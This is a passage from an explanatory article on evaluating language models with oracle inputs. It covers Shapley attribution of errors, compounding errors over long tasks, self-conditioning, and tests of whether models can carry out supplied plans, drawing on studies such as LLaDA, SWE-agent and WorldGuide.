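| Background, then labels | 50% | 100% | 17 points | 50 points |
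| Labels, then background | 67% | 100% | 33 points | 33 points |

In this example, background errors count for twice as much if the evaluator removes them last.

Bolya and colleagues instead measure each correction separately, applying it to the detector's original output. They point out that developers never eliminate all errors of one kind before starting on another, so the later stages of a sequence of corrections describe detectors that nobody will have. This is a good reason to use separate measurements when deciding what to improve next. But separate measurements leave out gains that appear only when corrections are combined, so they account for less of the total error.

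The ranking of errors also depends on how researchers define them. In *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More*, Borji and Iranmanesh (2019) found that classification errors were the largest group, but they included missed objects in that group. Bolya and colleagues put most missed objects in a separate category.

A fixed order is easier to defend when each oracle input refines the one before. For example, *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) labels the pages that contain the evidence for an answer, then the relevant regions of those pages, then the facts stated in those regions.

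### A study with every combination of two oracles

*What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* tested two oracles in all four combinations. Each of its 72 items consists of 16 images and a question. One image is a codebook that gives a made-up two-letter code for each of five colors and five head shapes. Another shows two characters holding different objects. The other 14 images are distractors showing characters with other combinations of color and head shape.

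The model has to give the code names of the characters holding two particular objects. To do this, it has to find those characters, recognize their colors and head shapes, look up four codes and combine them in the right order. The codes change with every item, so a model cannot learn them from earlier questions.

The codebook oracle is a written copy of the entire codebook. The character oracle is two sentences such as "The character holding the cup is blue and has a triangle head." Neither oracle contains the final code names, and the model sees all 16 images in every condition. An answer counts as correct only if it also ends with the required line beginning "Final answer:".

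| Model | No oracle | Codebook | Characters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.9% | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 33.3% | 95.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.8% | 18.1% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Average | 42.6% | 36.6% | 97.2% | 100% |

The character oracle produced the average gain of 54.6 points mentioned earlier (95% interval 46.3 to 63.0), while the codebook oracle lowered the score by 6.0 points. With both oracles, the models made no mistakes, so they could look up and combine the codes once they had the right information in writing.

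The main difficulty was therefore identifying the characters. A separate test on half of the items supports this. When asked only for the two characters' colors and head shapes, the models got the complete answer right 49.1% of the time. When given those descriptions and asked for the code names, they gave the right ones in 91.7% to 100% of cases, reading the codebook from its image. The study does not show which part of identifying the characters goes wrong, because the character oracle replaces several operations at once: finding the objects, recognizing colors and shapes, matching them to the right character and keeping the two characters in order.

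### Losses that came from the scoring

Each oracle has 216 pairs of results, one for each combination of model and item. Most of the apparent harm from the codebook oracle disappeared when the study rescored the answers by meaning alone, ignoring the required format.

| Oracle | Scoring | Right in both | Rescued | Lost | Wrong in both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | Format required | 65 | 14 | 27 | 110 | −6.0 points |
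| Codebook | Meaning only | 81 | 19 | 18 | 98 | +0.5 points |
| Characters | Format required | 91 | 119 | 1 | 5 | +54.6 points |
| Characters | Meaning only | 99 | 113 | 0 | 4 | +52.3 points |

With the codebook text in the prompt, the share of answers in the required format fell from 88.9% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 79.2% to 58.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Many of the questions counted as lost therefore had correct answers in the wrong format. With both oracles, every answer followed the format.

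Formatting does not explain GPT-4.1's drop from 46 right answers to 42, because the model followed the instructions every time. When only meaning counted, Claude Sonnet 5 gained three right answers and GPT-4.1-mini gained two, so the average of +0.5 points combines small changes in opposite directions. All of these changes could be due to chance, because each model answered each item only once per condition. Even if GPT-4.1 had lost four questions and gained none, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of 0.125.

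The 19 rescued and 18 lost questions could also be due to chance, or the codebook text could have helped on some questions and hurt on others. A second run without any oracle would have given some indication of which, by showing how many answers change when the prompt stays the same.

The rule for extracting a final answer can matter in the same way. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) examines whether models do better when they see candidate answers to a problem. Switching scoring rules reversed the verdict on 4.5% of responses in one condition and 10.5% in another. The paper's main comparisons kept their direction, but a smaller oracle gain might disappear or reverse. Evaluators can check this by rescoring the saved responses, without running the models again.

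### Sharing the credit between oracles

When an oracle's effect depends on what else the model has received, evaluators often summarize it with a **Shapley value**, the average gain from adding that oracle over every order in which all the oracles could be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

With two oracles there are only two orders. In the multi-image study, using the averages under strict scoring, the calculation is as follows.

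| Oracle | Gain when added first | Gain when added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 36.6 − 42.6 = −6.0 | 100 − 97.2 = +2.8 | −1.6 |
| Characters | 97.2 − 42.6 = +54.6 | 100 − 36.6 = +63.4 | +59.0 |
| Total | | | +57.4 |

The total equals the gain from both oracles together, 100 − 42.6 = 57.4 points. The gains from each oracle alone add up to only 48.6 points.

Flaws in the scores can distort the Shapley values computed from them. When answers are scored only on meaning, the codebook's value rises from −1.6 to +1.2 and the characters' value falls from 59.0 to 53.0, so the codebook's negative value under strict scoring was due to the required format. Averaging over both orders also hides that the codebook oracle appeared harmful when it came first and helpful when it came second, so evaluators should also report the score for every combination.

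Sometimes the order in which oracles are added makes hardly any difference. Chen and colleagues also tested every combination of their two oracles. Of the 140 questions that GPT-5.4 had missed, it got 21 right on a rerun without either oracle, 32 with the structure, 39 with the chemistry and 51 with both. The structure adds 11 right answers if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, while the chemistry adds 18 and 19. The Shapley values are therefore 11.5 and 18.5, close to the gains from each oracle alone, and there is little sign of questions that needed both.

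For *n* oracles, let *v*(*S*) be the score when the evaluator supplies the set of oracles *S*. The Shapley value of oracle *i* is

Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of oracles in it. The factor in the first brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the oracles in *S* come before *i*.

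Random variation is a further difficulty because the same *v*(*S*) appears in several of these sums. *llmSHAP* (2025), which uses Shapley values to measure how parts of a prompt influence a model's output, considers the case where researchers rerun the model each time they need a score. Taking more samples makes the values more stable, but they still need not add up exactly to the total. They do add up if the researchers save one result for each combination and reuse it, but the output then looks more predictable than it is. An oracle study can reduce this problem by averaging several runs for each combination, saving that average, and reporting confidence intervals for the Shapley values.

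### Five oracles for describing images

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Fix Where It Fails*, applied the method to models that describe an image as a list of relationships, such as "man, riding, horse". A model can miss a relationship at any of five points:

- Box: it fails to locate one of the two objects correctly.
- Name: it gives an object the wrong name.
- Pair: it never considers the two objects together.
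- Predicate: it chooses the wrong relationship between them.
- Rank: it puts the right answer too far down its list.

They corrected these errors in all 32 possible combinations and measured how many of the annotated relationships then appeared among the model's top 20. Correcting the boxes alone recovered no relationships. A model that has not located the horse has not paired it with the man either, so adding the horse's box still leaves the pair missing. If the evaluator corrects the errors in the order listed above, box correction gets no credit for any model, because the gain appears only after a later correction.

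Five corrections can be applied in 120 different orders, and Kim and colleagues report that the error that looked most important changed in up to half of them. Shapley values remove the need to choose an order. When a relationship needs both a corrected box and a corrected pair, each correction gets half the credit.

On the image collection VG150, all three models lost more points to missing pairs than to any other error. R1-SGG, a language model that also takes images, lost 27.9 points to box errors, while the two more conventional models lost 7.5 each. The conventional models also lost between 11.6 and 16.5 points to poor ranking, but R1-SGG lost none because it rarely lists more than 20 relationships.

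By the same analysis, better boxes would bring no improvement unless something also supplied the missing pairs, so a developer should not expect them to add 27.9 points. The Shapley value divides responsibility for the existing errors. Forecasting the effect of a particular repair requires the score with that repair in place.

The corrections in this study also differ from an oracle condition because Kim and colleagues edited the model's finished output instead of giving it the true boxes to work from. They can therefore say which parts of the output must change for a relationship to count as correct, but not whether the model would choose better predicates if it had the right boxes. TIDE has the same limitation because it works on saved predictions. The advantage of editing finished output is that the model's randomness cannot create differences between the 32 scores.

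Kim and colleagues then tested whether their diagnosis helped with repairs. They had a language-model agent write wrapper code for each image model to correct its errors without retraining it. In the first round, 60% of the repairs based on the diagnosis reduced the kind of error they targeted, compared with 41% when the researchers randomly reassigned the target errors among the same repairs. For the two conventional models, the search that used the diagnosis matched the final scores of searches without it after four or five of its 12 rounds. The diagnosis made little difference for R1-SGG, apparently because the missing boxes were easy to see from the output.

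This is encouraging evidence, but it does not isolate the contribution of the Shapley values. A second agent had also proposed and tested specific causes for the errors before the repairs began, which may explain some of the advantage. Each search ran only once, so another run might have shown a larger or smaller advantage.

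## Planning, knowledge and execution as separate abilities

Evaluators often sort the errors that remain after an oracle test into failures of planning, knowledge and execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines these terms and introduces a task meant to measure execution alone.

- **Planning** is deciding what steps to take, and in what order.
- **Knowledge** is information about the different types of step and how to combine them.
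- **Execution** is carrying out the steps in the plan.

In the ferry example, planning means deciding to look up the 2024 passengers, subtract the exemption and multiply by the charge. Knowledge includes how to read a table and multiply. Execution means finding the figure 48,260 and doing the arithmetic. A model that reads the 2023 column has made an execution error, even if its plan was correct.

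"Reasoning" is used less consistently. For Sinha and colleagues, a reasoning task requires planning and then execution. *ISA-Bench* (2026), which has models write programs in different machine instruction sets, uses the word to mean only planning. It grades the plan and the program separately and calls the difference a "reasoning–execution gap". *LongCoT*, a set of long problems whose individual steps are each manageable, attributes failures to limits in "long-horizon reasoning", although many of them might count as execution errors under the definitions above. Whether a failure counts as one of execution and not reasoning can therefore depend on which definition the evaluator uses.

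### A task with nothing left to plan

The prompt in Sinha and colleagues' task contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the evaluator names one or more words. The model adds their values to a running total, which starts at zero, and reports the new total. In one example, "alarm" has the value 88 and "coach" has −31, so the correct total after those two words is 57. In the next turn, the evaluator names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which brings the total to −39.

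If *D*(*k*) is the value of word *k*, the correct total after turn *t* is

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + Σ *D*(*k*)

where the sum runs over the words named in that turn.

The named words supply the plan, because they determine what to look up and in what order, and the instructions already cover what to do with each value. The dictionary supplies the knowledge. Each run uses new random values, so a model can't have memorized them. The model only has to find each value and add it to a running total.

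This is an oracle condition with no matching unassisted condition, because no version of the task requires the model to make its own plan. The experiment can show that execution fails even when a model has everything else it needs, but not what share of the failures in ordinary tasks comes from execution.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. It gets two steps in a row right with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. To find the length *H* that it completes half the time, set *p*ᴴ equal to ½ and take logarithms:

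*H* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |

When *p* is close to 1, *H* is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress on short tests can seem to slow down while the length of task a model can finish is still growing quickly.

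The formula *p*ᵗ assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline, because a run can recover from an error and succeed, and dependence between errors can make the true success rate much higher or lower than *p*ᵗ.

Results can match the formula simply because of how the average pass rate is calculated. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed each segment of a long computing task at an average rate of 0.88, and GLM-5.3-Flash at 0.74. Over six segments, these rates compound to 47% and 16%, which are the shares of runs that passed every segment. Each average is a geometric mean of the shares of runs that passed a segment after reaching it. Multiplying those shares gives the overall pass rate whether or not the errors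 are independent.

Averages across models can mislead in the other direction. The 15 models in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* averaged 63% on arithmetic procedures of five steps and 20% on procedures of 95 steps. If every step had the same success rate, 63% after five steps would imply about 91% per step, and accuracy after 95 steps would be only about 0.02%. The average probably falls more slowly because it combines strong and weak models. Once the weak models fail, most of the remaining accuracy comes from the strong ones, so the combined curve flattens even if errors compound within each model.

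### What happened over many turns

Sinha and colleagues gave seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, one word per turn and told them to answer without writing out any working. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B, the best of them, still had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy were constant, that would mean about 95.5% per turn, noticeably lower than its accuracy on the first turn.

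Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, so the assumption of constant accuracy was wrong. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so the fall was not simply the result of one wrong total making all the later ones wrong.

A rising error rate considerably shortens the tasks a system can complete. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a model in which the error rate starts at a base value and grows by a fixed amount with each step. At a constant error rate of 1% per step, a system would complete a 69-step task half the time. If the rate started at 1% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point with each step, that length would drop to fewer than 30 steps.

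Larger models kept going for many more turns than small ones, although the task required no more knowledge from them. Some of the counted errors were formatting failures, which usually occurred in about 10% of samples. Qwen3-8B had more because it often wrote the whole addition inside its answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90". These answers counted as errors because the experiment did not allow the model to write out its working.

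### Mistakes already in the history

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. The loss was smaller in larger models, and three much larger ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in those three. Sinha and colleagues call this **self-conditioning**. They suggest it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and another mistake is a likely way to continue a series of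 mistakes.

The planted errors are good evidence of a causal effect because the researchers chose them at random instead of waiting for hard questions to produce them. Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read another group's collection of failed agent runs and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, but they acknowledge that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective.

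A wrong entry in the history can also make later answers wrong without making the model less accurate at each step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. Partway through, Serval raised the number in one of the model's own past answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the later numbers stayed 10 too high. The model still added one correctly each time, so its step accuracy would look perfect. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

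Models may also repeat an earlier wrong answer. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation, and more than 75% of their wrong choices matched one of those answers.

### Thinking before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think before each answer, in a mode trained with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not remove self-conditioning.

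The thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the planted errors did not affect them. If so, they presumably added up all the words again instead of updating the last total. Removing older turns also helped a non-thinking model, but this works only because nothing before the latest total matters in this task. Asking models to recheck their previous totals gave mixed results, since the extra text used up the available space and the rechecking introduced new errors.

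Thinking also greatly increased how many words a model could handle in a single turn. Without any written working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six. The researchers then searched for the largest number of words at which each thinking model still gave the correct sum at least 80% of the time. These were the results in September 2025:

| Model | Words in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
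| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the compounding formula held, GPT-5's result would correspond to an accuracy of 99.99% per word and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 99.81%.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured newer models on related tasks. When adding a list of positive and negative numbers to a starting value, Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors and GPT-5.6 Terra was 95% accurate. Neither model's accuracy collapsed by the longest list tested, which had 320 numbers. Looking up single entries was error-free in tables of up to 1,000 entries. The lists contained numbers rather than words to look up, so the results don't show whether either model would beat GPT-5's 2,176.

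A large count in one turn may not require a long series of steps, because a model could in theory learn to add many numbers in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues note. They repeated the test with chains of small matrix multiplications, which are probably harder to do in parallel, and found the same pattern. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written working, and managed much longer chains with it.

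### Execution has parts of its own

When Sinha and colleagues tested the operations separately, models were almost perfect at looking up a value and at adding two numbers, however many turns they had already completed. Accuracy declined slowly when the models were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the values. The models mainly struggled to keep track of the total while doing something else.

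Serval's experiment shows that parts of one task can behave very differently. The model had to number each of 400 records, add two figures in it, and recognize records it had seen before. Without extra text, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, while its errors in recognizing repeats became several times more frequent after step 200. Serval then inserted, before each new record, a list of the codes already seen. This correct and relevant information roughly halved the rate of recognition errors, but the numbering failed in all 20 runs. A single accuracy score would have completely hidden the improvement in recognition. Irrelevant text also broke the numbering, so the cause may have been the presence of added text rather than its content. The result comes from one small model that produced no reasoning before answering.

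Pai and Xian (2026) separated keeping track of values from arithmetic more strictly in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, including some that the researchers had stopped during development.

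Pai and Xian contrast the 21 successes in 34 finished runs with the roughly 14% success rate that the compounding formula predicts at 99% accuracy per call. But the formula also predicts the observed rate if accuracy per call is about 99.75%, so the result is better evidence of high accuracy per call than of a flaw in the formula. Counting the unfinished runs as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

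Success on the MD5 task depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Without it, most runs failed early. The thinking models did well on the running-sum task without their earlier reasoning, because they could recover everything they needed from the dictionary and the list of words. The MD5 task required exact numbers from the previous step and a reliable record of which step came next.

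### Where planning ends

Sinha and colleagues define planning as choosing what to look up next, and execution as finding the value. When the evaluator gives the model one word per turn, the boundary is clear because the evaluator makes every choice. When the model gets 2,000 words in one turn, it has to keep its place in the list, and it may decide to add the numbers in groups or check a subtotal. These are decisions about which steps to take and in what order, even though the evaluator has supplied the "plan".

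One error in the MD5 runs is harder to classify. The instructions set out 64 rounds, but in seven of the long runs the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. This counts as an execution error because the model had the full procedure, but someone who saw only the tool calls could just as reasonably conclude that the model had chosen the wrong next step.

The boundary between planning and execution also depends on how detailed the plan is. "Add the value of *doubt* to the total" leaves the model to work out how to subtract 64 from 57, but a more detailed plan could set out that calculation digit by digit. If the plan for the ferry question said only "work out the charge from the passenger figure", the model would have to remember the exemption. Forgetting it would then be an execution error, although it would be a planning error if the model had written the steps itself. An evaluator who supplies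 a correct plan and sees no gain, as in the study of scientific tables, has therefore ruled out only the decisions made in that plan as the source of the model's errors.

Sinha and colleagues say their task requires no reasoning. That is true if reasoning means choosing the steps. But if it means working through intermediate results to reach an answer, the task is almost entirely reasoning, and it would be odd to deny this when thinking before answering raises the limit from a handful of words to hundreds. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a model can know every step of a long task and still fail to complete it. Failure on a long task is therefore not enough to show that the model didn't know the steps, an argument Sinha and colleagues make about puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

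### When execution changes the plan

In all these experiments, the right next step did not depend on what the model had already done. Agents usually act, look at the result and plan again in a loop. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents over many turns, the most common type of long-horizon error was a turn that was correct in itself but started from a wrong earlier result.

Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, tested an oracle plan in such a loop. Their system generates instructional videos, for example of someone folding a paper airplane. A Planner chooses the next action, an Executor generates a short clip of it, and the Planner looks at the clip before choosing again:

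action = Planner(goal, latest clip, recent history)
next clip = Executor(action, latest clip, memory)

An AI judge then determined whether each finished video achieved its goal.

| Version | Successful videos |
|---|---|
| Full system | 33.33% |
| Correct actions in place of the Planner's | 38.82% |
| Executor without memory of earlier clips | 27.56% |
| Planner unable to see the clips | 14.72% |
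| All actions chosen before the first clip | 11.71% |

Correct actions added 5.49 points, which is probably more than chance with about 980 test videos. This seems to suggest that perfect planning is worth about five points and that the Executor causes the other 61% of failures. The Executor is probably the weaker part, since a second AI judge that read the chosen actions as text rated 91.75% of the sequences as able to reach the goal if carried out properly.

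The figure of 5.49 points is still a poor measure of what better planning could add, because the oracle run changed more than the quality of the actions. It followed a fixed list of actions from a real video, in order, without reacting to what the Executor had produced. The last two rows of the table suggest that reacting adds around 20 points to the learned Planner's score. The oracle run lacked that advantage and still scored higher, so a planner that chose correctly and also reacted to the results might gain much more. The list was also imperfect. Three people checked a sample of the annotations and judged about 83% of the action descriptions correct.

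These actions may stop being correct once the model starts carrying them out. If the Executor fails to put the rice in the pan, "stir the rice" is the wrong next action, even though it was right in the original video. In a loop, the correct plan depends on how well the model has carried it out so far, so an evaluator cannot write it down in advance. Each clip shows the result of one action and is the starting point for the next, so improving the Executor would also change the clips the Planner works from.

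The same problem arises when an evaluator corrects an agent's history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 saved points at which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan. The models got 66% of the next few entries right after a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

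The models may have treated the rewritten step as finished and left the error in place. The two edits also differed in other ways, since the note came from the user and the rewritten entry appeared to be the agent's own. A second experiment avoids that difficulty by changing the state of a database separately from the message about it. When the change really was in the database, a message that it had succeeded raised task success to 49%, from 38% with a failure message. When the change was not in the database, the message that it had succeeded lowered task success to 28%, from 45% with a failure message.

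In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the history, so correcting the history is enough. When an agent acts on files, databases or grids, an evaluator who replaces its past actions with correct ones also has to put those files, databases or grids into the state the correct actions would have produced.

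## The argument from a correct plan to an execution limit

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a correct plan for every question in a test, and the model still gets half the questions wrong. The evaluator would naturally conclude, by elimination, that execution limits the model. The reasoning is that the task requires planning and execution, and the oracle supplies the plan, so the remaining errors must come from execution.

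Elimination works only if nothing else could have caused the errors, and that depends on five premises.

| Premise | How it can fail | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is correct and complete | It contains a mistake or leaves out something the answer needs | A person carries out the plan, and the evaluator grades the result |
| The model follows the plan | The model skips, reorders or replaces steps | A comparison of its steps with the plan, or a run with a deliberately wrong plan |
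| The conditions differ only in the plan | The extra text, new instructions or a different answer format change the score | Control inputs, and an own-plan condition with the same prompt |
| The model did not already have the plan | Supplying it changes nothing | The model writes its own plan, and the evaluator grades it |
| What remains is one ability | The remaining errors have several causes | Sorting those errors, then supplying another intermediate result |

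### An experiment with control plans

*Think First, Diffuse Fast* ran many of these checks, giving Sonnet's plans to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Most language models write one word after another, but a diffusion model starts with every word of the answer hidden and fills in words throughout the text over many rounds. The study's hypothesis is that such a model struggles to make the steps of a calculation fit together because it works on all of them at once, and that a plan gives it something fixed to work around.

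LLaDA solved 75.6% of the 1,319 grade-school math problems in GSM8K without a plan. In the main experiment, plans of about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) raised this to 87.2%. A separate experiment compared the real plans with several control inputs.

| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy | Change from no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real plan | 86.9% | +11.3 |
| Real plan, shuffled | 80.0% | +4.4 |
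| Random tokens | 78.2% | +2.6 |
| Nothing | 75.6% | |
| Real plan with altered numbers | 74.5% | −1.1 |
| Plan for a different problem | 71.0% | −4.6 |
| Plausible plan with the wrong approach | 59.3% | −16.3 |

### A correct and complete plan

Sonnet wrote its plans without seeing the answers, and some of the plans were wrong. Plans from weaker models lowered LLaDA's accuracy, to 74.0% with Llama 3.1 8B and to 68.8% with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

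A plan can also be too short. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining three numbers to reach a target, LLaDA solved 19.1% of 256 puzzles without a plan. It solved 16.8% with plans limited to 50 tokens and 39.5% with plans limited to 150. An evaluator who tried only the short plans might have blamed LLaDA's execution for failures that longer plans would have prevented.

Changing the values in each plan while keeping its strategy lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 12.4 points, to 1.1 points below the score with no plan. If LLaDA had ignored the values, the altered plans would have worked about as well as the real ones. This result therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that LLaDA follows a plan's strategy but is "robust" to its values. Either the correct values produced most of the gain from the real plans, or the wrong ones did enough harm to cancel the benefit of a sound strategy.

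### A model that follows the plan

LLaDA evidently followed its plans much of the time, since plans with a wrong approach lowered its score by 16.3 points. The study also found no failure in which LLaDA had ignored the plan. It cites measurements of attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text, but these are weaker evidence because random tokens also received a disproportionate share of attention.

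Other models follow plans less closely. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and test code. Its standard instructions describe four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. They labeled the agent's actions by phase and calculated three scores:

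- coverage: the share of planned phases that the agent carried out
- order: the share of planned phases that first appeared in the right order
- fidelity: the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or not, that the plan or the run contains

Overall compliance is the geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). An agent that writes the test before it looks at the code, then patches and validates, covers all four phases, but only three in order. Its compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. An agent that only finds the code and patches it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

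All four models departed from the plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproducing test on easier problems. When Liu and colleagues moved that test after the patch in the plan, Devstral-small often still wrote it first. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the number of solved problems for every model, so some failures under the original prompt were not failed attempts to follow the plan. The plan had apparently lost influence as the run grew longer.

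Training on familiar problems may also make a model less likely to follow what a prompt says. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 math problems and wrote 80 modified puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one puzzle about breeding rabbits, the rabbits are permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and produced the familiar Fibonacci sequence.

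To separate this from misreading, Jang and colleagues also calculated accuracy using only attempts whose opening paragraphs showed that the model had understood the changed condition. On those attempts at altered problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49.2% and the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 59.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference could be due to chance. The individual examples still show that a model can restate an instruction correctly and then not follow it.

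### Conditions that differ only in the plan

Part of LLaDA's gain did not depend on a readable plan. Random tokens accounted for 2.6 of the 11.3 points, and shuffled plans added another 1.8. That leaves 6.9 points, or 61% of the gain, for the content that shuffling destroyed. Doubling the number of rounds, which adds computation but no plan, raised accuracy to 79.3%, a gain similar to that from random tokens.

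The plans also made LLaDA fail problems it had previously solved. It lost about 8% of its correct answers on GSM8K, 22% on the harder problems of MATH500, and 55% on Countdown. On GSM8K, the reported rates correspond to about 230 rescued problems and 77 lost ones. The lost problems are almost half of the 169 that LLaDA missed with a plan. Some may reflect run-to-run noise, but LLaDA had solved all 77 without a plan, so they are poor evidence of an execution limit.

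Even a seemingly harmless addition to a plan can have side effects. When Liu and colleagues asked agents to finish by summarizing their changes, three of the four models behaved much as before, but DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed commands in 413 of 497 tasks, and its success rate fell sharply. The extra step had nothing to do with repairing the code, so difficulty carrying out a repair plan does not explain those failures.

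### A plan the model did not already have

Supplying a plan does not make the task easier for a model that already has it, such as the ferry model that misread the column. That model did fail in execution, but the lack of a gain alone could not have shown this. A model that lacked the plan and could not use it when given it would also have shown no gain.

A small average gain may therefore mean only that the model rarely lacked the plan. To learn how well the model executes plans it could not produce, an evaluator has to grade the model's own plans and look separately at the questions where they were wrong. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is partly about whether models already knew the algorithm that researchers gave them.

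LLaDA probably lacked something that Sonnet's plans supplied. When it wrote its own plan first, it scored 74.9%, about the same as with no plan. Llama 3.1 8B, which writes one word at a time, gained only half as much from Sonnet's plans on GSM8K, 5.7 points compared with LLaDA's 11.6. The study suggests that Llama already builds up a plan as it writes, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because both models rose from 19.1% to 31.2% on Countdown with the same plans.

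Liu and colleagues tested the premise in reverse by deleting SWE-agent's plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still went through many of the standard phases, and their success rates fell only slightly. DeepSeek-R1 often went straight from finding the code to patching it and solved far fewer problems. Comparing results with and without the plan would make planning look unimportant for the first two models, although they had already learned most of the plan in training.

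### One remaining ability

The 169 GSM8K failures had several causes.

| Cause of the failure | Problems | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan, wrong math | 100 | 59% |
| Correct answer in the wrong format | 31 | 18% |
| Misleading plan | 27 | 16% |
| No answer that the scorer could extract | 11 | 6.5% |

Of all problems, 12.8% were still marked wrong, but only 7.6% had a correct plan and wrong math. Accepting correct answers in the wrong format would have raised the score from 87.2% to 89.5%. Errors in carrying out the plan were still the largest group, so this partly supports the argument, but for a smaller share of the errors than the raw score suggests.

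"Wrong math" is also a broad label that could include a slip in multiplication, a number copied wrongly from the problem, or a misunderstood step of the plan. Giving LLaDA a calculator as well as the plan would show how many of the 100 problems it failed because of arithmetic errors.

### Continuing a stronger model's work

A model that receives a plan still has to carry out all of it. Several researchers have gone further and given the model part of the work, written by a stronger model. If execution were the only obstacle, the model should do better as less of the work remains.

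Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They began its reasoning with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's reasoning and let the model finish. On math problems that none of ten models could reliably solve, success rates averaged between 3.0% and 9.2%. On each model's own set of unsolved problems, the averages were between 19.7% and 35.0%.

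Many of these openings already contained the correct answer. For R1-Qwen-1.5B, 46.2% of the longest openings did, but the model answered only 43.0% of those problems correctly. In some cases, then, it must have been given the correct answer and failed to return it. That is a failure to recognize a correct result, which doesn't fit well under either planning or execution.

The models may have scored low because another model's style confused them. Li and Goyal tested this on problems that the models could always solve alone, and accuracy with a borrowed opening stayed between 98% and 99.7%. They conclude that the low scores reflect the models' own limits. The control shows that borrowed text does little harm on easy problems, but a model can solve those by ignoring the opening and starting again, so the control does not show that the model can use such text when it needs to.

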